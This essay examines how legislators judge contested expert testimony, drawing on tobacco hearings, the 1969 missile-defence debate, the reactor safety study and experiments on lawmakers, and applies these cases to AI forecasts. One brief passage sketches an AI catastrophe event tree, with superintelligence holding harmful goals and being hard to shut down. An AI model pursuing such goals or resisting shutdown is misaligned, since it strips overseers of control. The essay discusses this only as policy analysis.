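State legislatures heard many of the same arguments when they considered restricting smoking in workplaces. *Evidence and argument in policymaking* (Apollonio and Bero, 2009) examines the debates in six states. Five had passed laws between 1992 and 2002, while in North Dakota the bills had failed. Apollonio and Bero chose these states because they had kept usable records.

Three coders went through testimony and floor debates sentence by sentence. They sorted the arguments into four types: science and health, economics, ideology (such as rights and freedoms), and government procedure. A sentence could count as more than one type, so a claim that a survey showed 80% of Oregonians in favour counted as both scientific and ideological. The researchers also scored each law out of 42 for how well it protected people from smoke, taking off points if it stopped towns from passing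 stricter rules.

| State | Strength of law (out of 42) | Outside participants | Supporters among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | 33 | 67 | 49% |
| South Dakota | 17 | 28 | 64% |
| Florida | 14 | 42 | 59% |
| Oregon | 12 | 28 | 63% |
| Louisiana | 4 | 3 | None (one opponent) |
| North Dakota | 0 (bills failed) | 12 | 67% |

Both sides used every type of argument. Supporters of restrictions cited research on second-hand smoke, which opponents called "fundamentally flawed" or "invalid". Opponents warned of lost business, and supporters answered that restrictions would save money on health care. All seven tobacco representatives opposed restrictions. Among the other witnesses who took a position, 83% of business witnesses were opposed and all 43 health and charity witnesses were in favour.

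The share of scientific arguments predicted the strength of the law, with a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. Utah and North Dakota show that the balance of witnesses did not predict the result. Apollonio and Bero therefore suggest that advocates should talk more about science.

A study of six states is too small to fully support that advice. A legislature that already wants a strong law may spend more time on the evidence, and Utah's had appointed a task force to study second-hand smoke before it acted. The coders also counted attacks on the research as scientific arguments, and many speakers did little more than mention that studies existed. So the study does not show that legislators understood the science or were persuaded by it, but it does suggest that by the 1990s disputing the evidence was no longer enough to prevent a strong law.

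Apollonio and Bero also think their results fit the theory that legislators discount self-interested testimony. Louisiana is an awkward case for that theory because a tobacco lobbyist there sat with legislators in committee and dictated amendments line by line, until a ban on workplace smoking had become a requirement to put up signs.

### What a legislator can check

Ervin could not have settled the dispute over lung cancer, but he could have noticed when the industry contradicted itself. By 1964, the industry had said for a decade that nobody had proved smoking was dangerous. At the FTC's hearing that year, commissioners understood an industry lawyer, Thomas Austern, to say that warnings were unnecessary because everyone already knew smoking was dangerous. Austern insisted that he had said "alleged" danger, and the recording was too unclear to show whether he had.

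Legislators can also easily ask who funds a witness, though the answer helps only if it is honest. J. J. Boddewyn, an academic, agreed to testify to a New Zealand parliamentary committee for $10,000 plus travel, according to *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans*. He had not disclosed his industry ties in two earlier reports on advertising. But funding alone does not show that a finding is wrong. Ernst Wynder, who helped establish the link between smoking and cancer, thought scientists should accept the industry's money because the research was so expensive. Some industry-funded research was good science on topics other than smoking. Legislators would therefore learn more by also asking who chose the research topics and which ones the funder turned down.

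Internal data can show whether a company believes its own testimony. Companies rarely volunteer this data, so a committee needs subpoena power and a chair willing to use it. Waxman lost his chairmanship within a year of his tobacco hearing.

Independent replication is the best evidence of whether a claim is true. By 1956, researchers in five countries had done 16 studies, and all of them found an association between smoking and lung cancer. Even without following the statistics, a senator could see that so many separate teams were unlikely to have made the same mistake. Yeaman recognized the strength of this argument too. In 1963 he warned his colleagues that the Surgeon General's committee consisted of scientists who had not previously taken sides, and he hoped the industry would not just repeat "not proven".

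### When the company announces the danger

Tobacco companies had an obvious reason to deny that their products were dangerous, but some AI executives warn that AI is dangerous. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has asked for binding rules on his own industry, and several members of Congress suspect that he would profit from them. A legislator who learned from tobacco to distrust witnesses with a financial stake will not get a clear answer from that rule about whether to believe such warnings.

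Lawmakers who distrust a witness should ignore the statement rather than believe the opposite. Campbell would probably have denied that nicotine was addictive whether or not it was, so members could learn almost nothing from his denial, and the evidence of addiction had to come from other sources.

An executive's warning is harder to weigh. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses some serious danger, and that an executive would warn about it 80% of the time if it were real. What she should conclude from a warning depends on how often he would give one for his own gain if the danger were imaginary:

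| Chance of a warning if the danger is imaginary | Her estimate after hearing the warning |
|---|---|
| 80% | 10% |
| 40% | 18% |
| 8% | 53% |

Her answer depends almost entirely on a guess about his motives. She has reason to distrust the other side too, since many of the people who play down the danger sell AI or the chips it runs on.

Lawmakers can examine motives more easily in a proposed law than in a warning. The tobacco industry, too, preferred a certain kind of regulation. Gray told the House committee in 1965 that cigarettes needed no new rules, but that any rules should come from Congress and not from states or cities. Members could see what the companies stood to gain by reading the clauses that blocked stronger warnings. Lawmakers today can read an AI bill the same way, by checking which companies it exempts, who can afford to comply and which state laws it displaces.

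Comparing a company's private risk assessments with its testimony can show whether it has exaggerated the risks or, as the tobacco companies did, hidden them. Congress could request the same files in either case, and outside evaluators could repeat the company's tests on its current models.

Neither step would establish whether a forecast is correct. The tobacco companies' files contained experiments on a product people had smoked for decades. An AI company has no such results for a system it has not built, so its files might prove that an executive sincerely expects superintelligence in two years without showing whether he is right.

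## Nuclear hearings: missile defence in 1969 and reactor risk in the 1970s

In 1969 the US Senate also had to judge an unfinished technology. President Nixon wanted money for Safeguard, an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system that would shoot down Soviet warheads before they hit American missiles. The case for it rested partly on a forecast that few American missiles would survive a surprise attack in the mid-1970s. In 1975 a government study estimated the probabilities of reactor accidents of a kind that had never happened. Both sets of forecasters showed enough of their work for critics to check it, whereas AI forecasters usually show Congress less.

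### A one-vote margin

The government's technical experts had already rejected a bigger system. In January 1967, the past and present presidential science advisers and Pentagon research directors met at the White House to consider whether a nationwide defence against Soviet missiles would work. None of them thought it would, according to *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?* (Doty, 1972). Doty, a Harvard biochemist who advised the government on arms control, clearly sympathised with the ABM's opponents.

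That September the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced a lighter system called Sentinel to defend against a hypothetical Chinese attack. Residents protested when the army began acquiring land for missile sites near Boston, Chicago and other cities. In March 1969 Nixon renamed the system Safeguard and assigned essentially the same weapons to protect the country's 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

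In August the Senate backed Safeguard by 51 to 50 on the critical vote, with the vice president breaking the tie. *The ORSA Guidelines Report*, a later retrospective, calls the debate "salutary" because it was the first to explore the technological arguments fully in public. But by then almost every expert had taken a side, so senators had no neutral expert to assess the competing claims.

### Would 5% of the missiles survive, or 25%?

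In May 1969 John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, said that possibly "fewer than 100" of more than 1,000 American missiles would survive a Soviet attack in 1975, as reported in the Press' *Effect Of Nuclear Attack Estimated* (1969). He assumed that the Soviet Union would by then have 500 of its large SS-9 missiles, each with three warheads. In 1969 it had just over 200.

Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the University of Chicago who supported Safeguard, estimated that about 5% of the Minutemen would survive. George Rathjens, a former weapons analyst who opposed it, estimated at least 25%. They made different assumptions about the accuracy and power of Soviet warheads, the strength of the American silos and how the Soviet Union would aim its missiles.

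Much of the argument was about a tactic called reprogramming. If one Soviet missile failed, a spare would take over its target, so the Soviets would not have to aim extra warheads at every silo in advance. Wohlstetter assumed the Soviet Union could replace most failed missiles this way, but Rathjens knew of no reason to believe that either country had such a technique.

A simplified calculation shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose 1,500 warheads attack 1,000 silos, and 80% of the warheads work. A working warhead destroys its silo if it lands within a lethal distance, R. Analysts measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the distance from the target within which half the warheads land. If misses scatter in the usual bell-shaped way, a working warhead destroys its silo with probability

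p = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

If R is twice the CEP, p is about 94%. An attacker who can replace failures lands one working warhead on each of 800 silos and two on each of the other 200, and about 51 silos survive. An attacker who cannot replace them has to aim two warheads at 500 silos and one at each of the rest, and 156 survive. The table changes one input at a time:

| Attack | Silos surviving if spares replace failures | Silos surviving if they do not |
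|---|---|---|
| 1,500 warheads, 80% reliable, R twice the CEP | 5% | 16% |
| The same, but the CEP is 50% larger | 25% | 31% |
| The same as the first row, but 1,000 warheads | 25% | 25% |
| The same as the first row, but 60% reliable | 16% | 31% |

These are round numbers for illustration, and Rathjens and Wohlstetter differed on several inputs at once. But either somewhat worse accuracy or a one-third cut in the number of warheads is enough alone to raise 5% to 25%. A senator could not conclude from the gap between their estimates that either man had miscalculated or was dishonest. Doty thought the calculation needed only high-school mathematics, and that identical assumptions would have produced identical answers.

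The experts disagreed even about how much reprogramming mattered. Rathjens called it the major difference between his analysis and Wohlstetter's. Amoretta Hoeber and David McGarvey sided with Wohlstetter. In *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972), a collection of letters, they replied that he had obtained nearly the same result without reprogramming by assuming that each SS-9 carried more but smaller warheads. This is arithmetically plausible, since 2,000 equally effective warheads with no replacements leave 6% of the silos in the simplified model.

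### The question that mattered more

Rathjens could have accepted Wohlstetter's figure instead of his own 25% and still opposed Safeguard, because his main concern was whether the system would work. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee that Minuteman would become vulnerable at some point in the 1970s, and that whenever this happened, Safeguard would do "very, very little" to help it survive.

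Doty divides the decision into three questions: whether Minuteman needed protection, whether Safeguard would provide it, and whether having Safeguard would serve a political goal worth the price. Supporters concentrated on the first question, while opponents concentrated on the second. No one seriously challenged the administration's political argument that Safeguard would be a bargaining chip in arms talks, and senators who accepted it could vote for Safeguard even if they expected it to fail to protect Minuteman.

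The opponents had a strong case against Safeguard as the remedy. Richard Garwin, a physicist on the President's Science Advisory Committee, explained in his letter to the journal that a small Soviet force would leave enough Minutemen intact without Safeguard, while a large one would overwhelm it. Safeguard would be useful only against a force between those two sizes. If the sizes were 10% apart, he wrote, the Soviet Union would have trouble building a force between them even if it wanted to. The Soviet Union could also aim at the two large radars that the defence of Minuteman depended on.

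If Safeguard could stop 100 warheads, the Soviet Union could offset this with 34 more SS-9s, which would take about eight months at the administration's own projected rate of 50 a year.

Hoeber and McGarvey objected that Garwin was comparing a fixed defence with a growing threat, when the United States could expand its defence too. That is a fair criticism of a general argument against missile defence. But the Senate was voting on Safeguard as proposed, and Garwin compared buying it to buying a 200-foot rope for a 300-foot descent.

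### An inquiry into the witnesses

In November 1969, three months after the vote, Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America (ORSA), of which he was a member, to examine his opponents' professional conduct. Operations research uses mathematics to analyse practical decisions. ORSA appointed a committee of six. The scientists under investigation did not belong to ORSA and refused to take part. In September 1971 ORSA published the committee's findings with a set of guidelines for analysts.

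The committee largely vindicated Wohlstetter. Joseph Alsop, a columnist who agreed with him, quoted its harshest findings in an article reprinted in the Congressional Record's *The ABM Issue and the Security of the Nation* (1971). The committee had found misleading analyses, unverifiable results and a failure to separate the roles of analyst and advocate. It accused Rathjens of leaving out data that would have weakened his case. It also found that two of his allies, Jerome Wiesner and Steven Weinberg, had presented calculations as official when they were not.

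Some of the errors were real. Rathjens admitted that he had wrongly accused Wohlstetter of assuming that the Soviet Union could replace every failed missile, when Wohlstetter had assumed that it could not replace 15% of the failures. Hoeber and McGarvey gave another example, which would have mattered to a senator comparing the costs of different defences. Rathjens, Wiesner and Weinberg had charged the cost of all 12 planned Safeguard sites to the defence of Minuteman, although the system had other purposes too.

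But less than two of the committee's 63 pages on the debate addressed whether Safeguard would solve the problem. There the committee criticised the administration for avoiding "the basic issue" of how easily an opponent could counter a defence. Douglas Brooks, an ORSA member, thought the committee would have condemned both sides if it had given this failure its proper weight.

The committee also demanded more proof from one side than from the other. It allowed Wohlstetter to assume reprogramming because he did not claim that anyone could do it yet, and it spent nine pages suggesting how it might work. It was much stricter with Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who doubted that Soviet submarines could pin Minuteman missiles in their silos by exploding warheads overhead. The committee wrote that to challenge that possibility, critics had to consider all reasonable tactics and "demonstrate that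 none of them will succeed".

It proposed a similar rule for the whole debate. Supporters would have to show that the ABM was desirable in one reasonable set of future circumstances, and opponents would have to show that it was undesirable in every such set. Garwin could not make sense of this rule. He pointed out that car insurance is worth having in some futures, but whether to buy it depends on its cost and on how likely those futures are.

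Other objections concerned fairness. Five members of ORSA's council opposed publication because they thought the society should not act as a court. The Federation of American Scientists had campaigned against the ABM. Its newsletter *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971) reported that one of the six investigators had been a Pentagon official during the debate and that Rathjens had earlier removed him from a post. According to Alsop, the investigator denied holding a grudge. Leslie Edie, the society's vice president, defended its right to criticise outsiders, arguing that statisticians may criticise bad statistics whoever produces them.

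### What an audit can settle

An audit can check arithmetic, quotations, sources and whether a witness has described an opponent's position correctly, but it can't establish how many SS-9s the Soviet Union will have in six years or whether its generals would risk their country on an untested tactic. Doty traced the problem to the origins of operations research. Wartime analysts had records of where bombs fell, but nobody had fought a war with nuclear missiles on both sides, so their successors used assumptions instead of data.

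An audit can also mislead the readers who need it most. Among the people Doty knew who understood the subject, all the ABM's opponents criticised the report, and all but one of the ABM's supporters approved of it. But several experienced policymakers from other fields read it carefully and decided that it had made a strong case against the scientists. Like legislators, they could understand the charge that Rathjens had misread a graph, but could not easily tell whether this mattered. Howard Margolis, an analyst who had written a long study of the debate, said in a comment published by the Federation of American Scientists that the supposed misreading had no effect on the estimate Rathjens gave the Senate.

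The findings came two years after the vote. By the spring of 1972, Doty wrote, the government had spent another $4 billion. The Pentagon had already conceded in 1970 that the threat might turn out to be "considerably larger" than Safeguard could handle. Rathjens had raised his estimate of how many missiles would survive, because the Soviet Union seemed less likely to equip its SS-9s with effective multiple warheads in time. Safeguard became fully operational in September 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to shut it down. The attack never came, so there is no way to tell whether 5% or 25% was closer.

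Even late audits might improve future testimony. Donald Rumsfeld, then an adviser to Nixon, congratulated the society and predicted that experts would be "considerably more careful" when testifying to committees. Doty agreed that some might calculate more carefully, but expected fewer to be willing to testify.

Doty preferred to have the checking done during the hearings. He proposed that a committee hire a small, balanced group of respected scientists who would agree to stay out of the public debate. They would help choose witnesses, question them, demand written answers and recommend another session if the testimony still conflicted. Doty rejected full courtroom procedure because members of Congress, unlike judges, do not have time to master the details. Such a group could have asked Wohlstetter and Rathjens to redo the calculation with each other's assumptions, which would probably have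 taken an afternoon. Later in 1972, Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment as its own source of technical advice.

### Multiplying the odds of a reactor accident

The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted to know how likely a serious reactor accident was. No American power reactor had ever had an accident that killed members of the public, so a study led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, calculated the probability from how likely individual parts were to fail. Stephen Hanauer, a safety official at the commission, was persuaded but uneasy. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" he wrote, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400.

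Rasmussen's team used event trees, which start with something going wrong, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branch each time a safety system either works or fails. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and the containment building then fails one time in ten. Multiplying these probabilities gives a one-in-a-million chance per year of that accident. The analyst repeats this for every branch and adds up the probabilities of those that end in a release of radiation.

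Multiplying the probabilities works only if each one is estimated given what has already failed. If two emergency pumps each fail one time in 100 and their failures are independent, they fail together one time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a flood or a maintenance mistake, they fail together about one time in 1,000. An analyst who overlooks these shared causes would underestimate the chance of losing both pumps by a factor of about ten.

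Errors in the probabilities multiply too. If an accident requires four failures and the analyst knows each probability only to within a factor of three, the estimate could be off by a factor of 81. Independent errors tend to partly cancel, which would reduce this to a factor of about nine. So an analyst who wrongly assumes independence can understate both the risk and the uncertainty.

The study estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and calculated that most melts would kill few people. Its executive summary compared the risk of dying in a reactor accident with the risk of dying from other causes, including car crashes and meteorites. Such comparisons are easy for a busy politician to remember, but they made the reactor and car-crash figures look equally reliable. The car-crash figure came from recorded deaths, while Rasmussen's team had derived the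 reactor figure from a long chain of assumptions. The American Nuclear Society's history lists "unsound risk comparisons" among the reasons for the study's hostile reception.

### The Lewis review

Representative Morris Udall, an Arizona Democrat whose subcommittee had held hearings on the study, pressed the NRC to have it reviewed. The commission appointed seven experts under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California. They included Frank von Hippel, a prominent critic of the industry's safety claims, and Walter Loewenstein, who worked for the electricity companies' research institute. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method worthwhile but had serious complaints about how Rasmussen's team had used and presented it.

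The reviewers could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. But they were sure that the study had "greatly understated" how wrong those probabilities might be, according to an NRC account of the review. Lewis repeated the point in a television interview, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, and said he thought Rasmussen agreed.

Although the estimate was as likely to be too high as too low, greater uncertainty about it raises the average risk. If the true chance of a core melt lies within a factor of five of one in 20,000 per reactor per year, a country with 100 reactors should expect a melt somewhere between every 40 years and every 1,000 years. If the factor is 50, the range runs from every four years to every 10,000. Someone who thinks the two ends of the range equally likely would put the average chance per reactor at about one in 7,700 a year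 in the first case and one in 800 in the second, which is almost ten times as high.

Reviewers closer to the industry also thought the study overconfident. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* examined the Lewis review alongside earlier ones by the utilities' research institute. It concluded that Rasmussen's average risk was most likely 12 times too high and that his error bars were too small by a factor of 13. The Lewis group did not think anyone could tell whether the estimate was too high or too low, but it agreed that the range was much too narrow.

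Lewis and his colleagues also criticised the executive summary as a poor description of the study. It did not convey the full consequences of an accident or emphasise the uncertainty enough, and it had "lent itself to misuse" in public discussion, according to the NRC. The study itself was so unclear that outside experts had struggled to follow its reasoning, and Rasmussen's team had ignored or evaded some of the experts' good criticisms.

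In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. In a statement quoted by WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, the NRC also said it did not "regard as reliable" the study's figure for the overall risk of reactor accidents. On 28 March, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania.

One accident cannot show that the estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years was wrong, although at that rate 100 reactors would have one only about every 200 years. The study had found that small leaks and operators' mistakes were important sources of risk, and both contributed to the accident. Its account of how reactors fail was therefore more useful than its estimate of the overall probability. The NRC still uses the study's method, together with engineering judgement.

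Udall's intervention worked better than the ORSA inquiry. The Lewis group examined a document rather than the ethics of individual witnesses, included members from both camps and reported to an agency that could act on its findings. The review still took three years, during which anyone in Congress could quote the summary as a government-backed finding.

### Forecasts that a critic can take apart

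Rathjens could say which of Wohlstetter's assumptions he rejected, and anyone could change that assumption and see how the result changed. The Lewis group could not follow every step of the reactor study, but it could see enough to conclude that the study's range was too narrow. Many AI forecasts reach lawmakers with much less of the working shown. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction is a personal judgement, so a critic who would put the risk at 1% has no step to dispute.

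Samuel Hammond's testimony in September 2025 was more like the missile calculation, because a lawmaker could have assumed a longer doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete and calculated a later date. But he left the step from day-long tasks to transformative AI largely to judgement. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2026 gave the Senate an event, a date and a probability, could hardly have listed the assumptions behind them in a five-minute statement.

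Writing out the steps does not make a forecast accurate. An event tree for AI catastrophe could have branches for whether companies build superintelligence, whether it has harmful goals and whether anyone can stop it. Five steps at 80% each give a 33% chance of catastrophe, and five at 60% give 8%, so modest disagreements about each step lead to very different overall estimates. The steps are also unlikely to be independent. A company that rushes to build a system first may test it less and find it harder to shut down, just as one flood can disable two pumps. Reactor engineers had records of how often pumps and valves failed, but AI forecasters are closer to the missile analysts, who had no record of the event they were predicting.

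In 1969 the two sides sometimes disagreed even about the facts because of secrecy. A committee trying to check an AI forecast may have the same trouble, because AI companies hold much of the evidence.

The Safeguard debate also suggests asking whether a vote depends on the disputed forecast. Senators spent months on a dispute over how many missiles would survive, though Rathjens would have opposed Safeguard either way. A committee considering the Kill Switch Act could likewise spend a hearing on whether AI research will be automated in 2028 or 2040 without asking whether the switch would work.

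## Experiments on how politicians use expert information

A hearing record shows what experts told a committee, but not whether they changed anyone's mind. A senator who voted for Safeguard after hearing that only 5% of the Minutemen would survive might have voted for it anyway. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly choosing which politicians receive a piece of information, then comparing them with the rest. If the groups are large enough, the information is the only important difference between them.

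Some experiments measure engagement, such as whether a legislator clicks on a link. Others measure beliefs, and a few track public positions, such as votes or cosponsorship (formally adding one's name to a colleague's bill). A legislator who opens an expert's email may not believe it, or may believe it and still not change her vote.

### Emails about AI

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to send emails about AI to roughly 7,300 state legislative offices. Their article, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, compares three kinds of message. Some emails told a story, such as Robert Williams's mistaken arrest because of facial recognition. Others offered expert information with fact sheets. The control emails gave only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each kind had one version about competition and the economy and another about ethics,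 and the researchers randomly assigned each office one of the six emails.

Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by counting clicks on the stories and fact sheets, as well as registrations and attendance for a webinar that December. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, so stories worked at least as well. Legislators of either party engaged equally with the ethical and economic versions. Legislatures with more staff and resources engaged more, as did those in states that had not yet legislated on AI.

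These are relative increases. If 10% of the control offices had engaged, expert information would have raised the figure only to about 13%. Schiff and Schiff did not measure what legislators believed afterwards or how they voted. Stories can attract attention without persuading. *When Tried and True Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (2021), which tested messages about public investment in childcare, found that stories could even reduce state legislators' support. The AI emails also did not present two experts who disagreed, so the results provide little evidence about what a legislator does with conflicting forecasts.

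There is little other evidence of this kind. Scott et al. (2023) tested a way of emailing research to state legislators, and they note that very few earlier experiments had examined whether sending research to policymakers affects their use of it.

### Briefings on real bills

Adam Zelizer measured public positions instead. He spent two years working for the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group of members interested in veterans' affairs, in a state legislature he does not name. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) selected 76 legislators and 16 real bills, then briefed each legislator in person on four of the bills, drawn at random. He explained the problem each bill addressed, what it would change in the law and what it would cost, and left a short written report. One bill would have stopped military training courses from using up students' eligibility for a public scholarship,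 at a cost of more than $200,000 a year.

Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills Zelizer had briefed them on and 8.1% of the others. After adjusting for differences between bills and between legislators, he estimated that the briefings raised cosponsorship by five percentage points, an increase of more than 60%. The briefings probably did more than remind legislators that a bill existed, because the effect was about as large for bills that reached the floor, which everyone would have noticed.

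The briefings pointed out a serious drafting error in one bill. Legislators who heard about it were 16 percentage points less likely to cosponsor the bill and 17 points less likely to vote for it. Zelizer finds this reassuring because it suggests that legislators care whether a bill is well made. But the sponsor had corrected the error before the vote, so some briefed legislators may have been acting on outdated information. The same could happen with AI forecasts that change every few months. This evidence comes from only one bill, which Zelizer singled out after seeing what happened to it.

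The briefings mainly moved legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's bills. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), Zelizer therefore concludes that better information increased polarisation. He explains the pattern with a simple model in *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”* (2018). Each legislator has an ideal policy, xᵢ, on a scale from 0 to 1, but does not know exactly what policy, x, a bill would produce. Her expected benefit from the bill is

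E[u] = −(x̄ − xᵢ)² − Var(x)

Here x̄ is the result she expects, and Var(x), the variance, measures how uncertain she is. She becomes much more likely to support the bill when this value reaches a threshold.

Suppose the threshold is −0.05 and everyone expects a bill's result to be 0.5 but thinks it could be anywhere from 0 to 1. A legislator whose ideal is 0.6 values the bill at −0.093, and one whose ideal is 0.1 values it at −0.243. A briefing then narrows the possible results to between 0.4 and 0.6. Both valuations rise by 0.08, to −0.013 and −0.163. Only the first legislator crosses the threshold, so their positions move apart even though both learned the same amount from the briefing.

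This model predicts that legislators will support fewer bills if rival AI forecasts make them less sure what a bill would achieve. Uncertainty about the danger itself might lead them to support more bills, because it can raise the average risk, as it did with reactor accidents.

The legislature Zelizer studied was unusually likely to show an effect. It had 579 registered lobbyists, none of whom represented veterans. It had also abolished its joint committee on veterans' affairs, and the share of veterans bills that the median House member cosponsored then fell from 12.5% to 4.7%. Members had little information on a popular subject, and someone they had reason to trust supplied it. Legislators who deal with AI hear from many lobbyists, and a one-page report might add little.

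His method would still be useful for AI briefings. Many British politicians signed ControlAI's statement after a briefing, but some of them might have signed without one. The campaign could have estimated how many by randomly choosing which members to invite first, then comparing the share of them who signed with the share among members still waiting.

### Officemates and the other party

Legislators often rely on cue-taking, or following a colleague's position instead of studying the question themselves. To measure this, Zelizer repeated the briefings the next year with 81 legislators and another 16 bills, never briefing two people in the same office on the same bill. He then combined the data from both years and examined members who shared offices.

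Members cosponsored a bill 10.4% of the time when nobody in their office had received a briefing on it. Zelizer estimated that receiving a briefing raised this rate by 4.5 percentage points, and that having only an officemate receive it raised the rate by 3.5 points. When both received it, which could happen only in the first year, the increase was 11.8 points. This is more than the two separate effects combined, so hearing the same information from two people seems to have had an additional effect.

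The cues had an effect of 8.6 points on bills that reached the floor, but almost no effect on bills that died in committee. In *Is Position-Taking Contagious?*, Zelizer takes this as support for older interview studies in which members said they looked for advice late, when they had to vote. According to research described by the Niskanen Center, members of Congress also take cues from their best-informed colleagues and follow new ones when those colleagues change.

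The estimate for cues is less certain than the one for briefings. In the first year's data alone, an officemate's briefing had no effect by itself. Members also choose their officemates, so the cues may have spread through friendships that would exist without a shared office.

In the second year, an advocate from a veterans' interest group briefed some of the legislators in place of the caucus staffer. The advocate's briefings raised cosponsorship by 0.7 points and the staffer's by 4.4. Each estimate had a standard error of more than 3.5 points, so the advocate and the staffer could easily have been equally persuasive, and the gap is weak evidence that legislators discount lobbyists.

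No legislator in these experiments shared an office with a member of the other party. An AI forecast that spread through such offices would reach many members who never met the forecaster, but mostly in one party, as in the Democratic group chat on AI. A mistaken forecast would also spread through cues as easily as a good one.

Zelizer's third experiment took place in a bipartisan caucus for first-term legislators. Its 16 members proposed 45 bills, and the staff chose one from each member at random for discussion. Nine members attended, which left 25 bills, nine of them selected for discussion. Among attendees from the party opposite the sponsor's, cosponsorship was 38% for the selected bills and 10% for the rest. Across the whole chamber, selection raised cosponsorship by members of the opposite party by 4.4 points, from 3.9%, and had no effect on cosponsorship by the sponsor's own party.

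Members who rarely talk to the other side may have more to learn from it. The meetings also received little press attention, like the House's AI roundtable in April 2026. But the sponsors had picked bills they thought suited a bipartisan audience, which would exclude much of the dispute over AI. The effect on votes is also uncertain. Only eight bills reached a vote, and opposing-party support was ten points higher for the selected bills, or 35 points higher after Zelizer adjusted for ideology. He found no evidence that discussing a bill made it more likely to be amended or to pass.

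A bill on child booster seats, which was not part of the experiment, shows how quickly lawmakers can change position when they learn something new about their voters, even if they learn nothing new about child safety. After the sponsor discussed the bill at a caucus meeting, a Republican cosponsored it, and two-thirds of the House voted for it. Conservative activists then objected to the regulation and its cost. The legislature recalled the bill from the governor's desk, and two-thirds of the House now opposed it.

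Two earlier experiments that Zelizer cites suggest that such information can strongly affect votes. In one, campaign emails in favour of a bill on smoke-free workplaces raised the chance that a legislator would support it by 8 to 14 percentage points. In the other, some legislators who learned that their constituents opposed a tax cut were up to 50 percentage points more likely to vote against it. A change in a member's vote on AI is therefore weak evidence that the member has accepted a forecast.

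### Misreading unwelcome evidence

Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, tested whether Danish city councillors could read a simple table correctly when they disliked the answer. They invited all 2,445 councillors to a survey in November 2014, and 954 took part. The councillors first gave their views on whether public or private organisations provide better services, a long-running dispute in Danish politics.

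Some of the councillors then saw invented figures for two schools, one with 107 satisfied and 32 dissatisfied parents and the other with 47 satisfied and 9 dissatisfied. The second school performed better, because 84% of its parents were satisfied, but a careless reader might pick the first for its larger number. The schools were called A and B for some councillors and "public" and "private" for others, with the better figures randomly assigned to one or the other. Other councillors answered a similar question about road maintenance.

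About three-quarters of councillors answered correctly when the labels were neutral, whatever their politics. With the real labels, their answers depended on whether they liked the result. Baekgaard and colleagues estimated that, among councillors with the strongest views, 84–98% were right when the figures supported their side, but only 38–61% when the figures contradicted it. The low end of that range is below the 50% expected from guessing. The pattern was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons.

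Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means interpreting evidence to reach a preferred conclusion. The researchers expected more evidence to overcome it. In another experiment, they gave councillors one, three or five rows of figures on patients' recovery after injuries, all favouring the same provider. When the private provider was better, the gap in correct answers between its strongest supporters and opponents grew from 28 points with one row to 50 with five. Most of this increase came from councillors who liked the answer and found it more often, while those who disliked it hardly changed. When the public provider was better, the gap also grew, but the increase could have been due to chance.

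The experiment can't show that sending a sceptical legislator more AI benchmarks is useless. The figures were invented, the councillors had no reason to spend long on them, and the survey did not let them answer "don't know". It tested whether they read a table correctly, not whether they changed their views on public services. A councillor who knew many good public schools might also have drawn on that experience, which would be sensible in real life, although the question asked only about the table. Dahlmann and Petersen, who worked on the study, write in *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs* that they expect evidence to affect politicians' attitudes eventually, because few can stay credible while denying unambiguous facts for years.

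Baekgaard and colleagues gave the same survey to 1,006 Danish citizens and found about as much bias as among politicians. Politicians' bias may be harder to correct, though. *Motivated reasoning and policy information* reports that they resist attempts to reduce it more than the general public does. Making people justify their interpretations has reduced bias in some studies, but mostly among students and ordinary citizens.

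### Accepting it when experts agree

American officials did better in a different kind of test. In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Nathan Lee (2021) surveyed local and state policymakers across the country and showed them established expert findings on three policy debates. Some findings were more welcome to Republicans and others to Democrats. Lee compared officials who had seen a finding with those who had not, and compared the same officials' answers before and after seeing one. On average, officials moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards the evidence, whether or not it suited their party.

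Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran Lee's analysis and got nearly identical results. This confirms the calculations, although they did not survey a new group of officials. A newer experiment with local officials also found that strong evidence can change attitudes, according to Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*

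Lee's results are compatible with the Danish ones. The Danish councillors had to work out an answer from raw numbers, which gave them a chance to get it wrong in their own favour, whereas Lee told officials what experts had concluded. If this explains the difference, a committee would learn more from a plain statement of what experts agree on than from their data. That would not help much with AI timelines, because experts do not agree on them.

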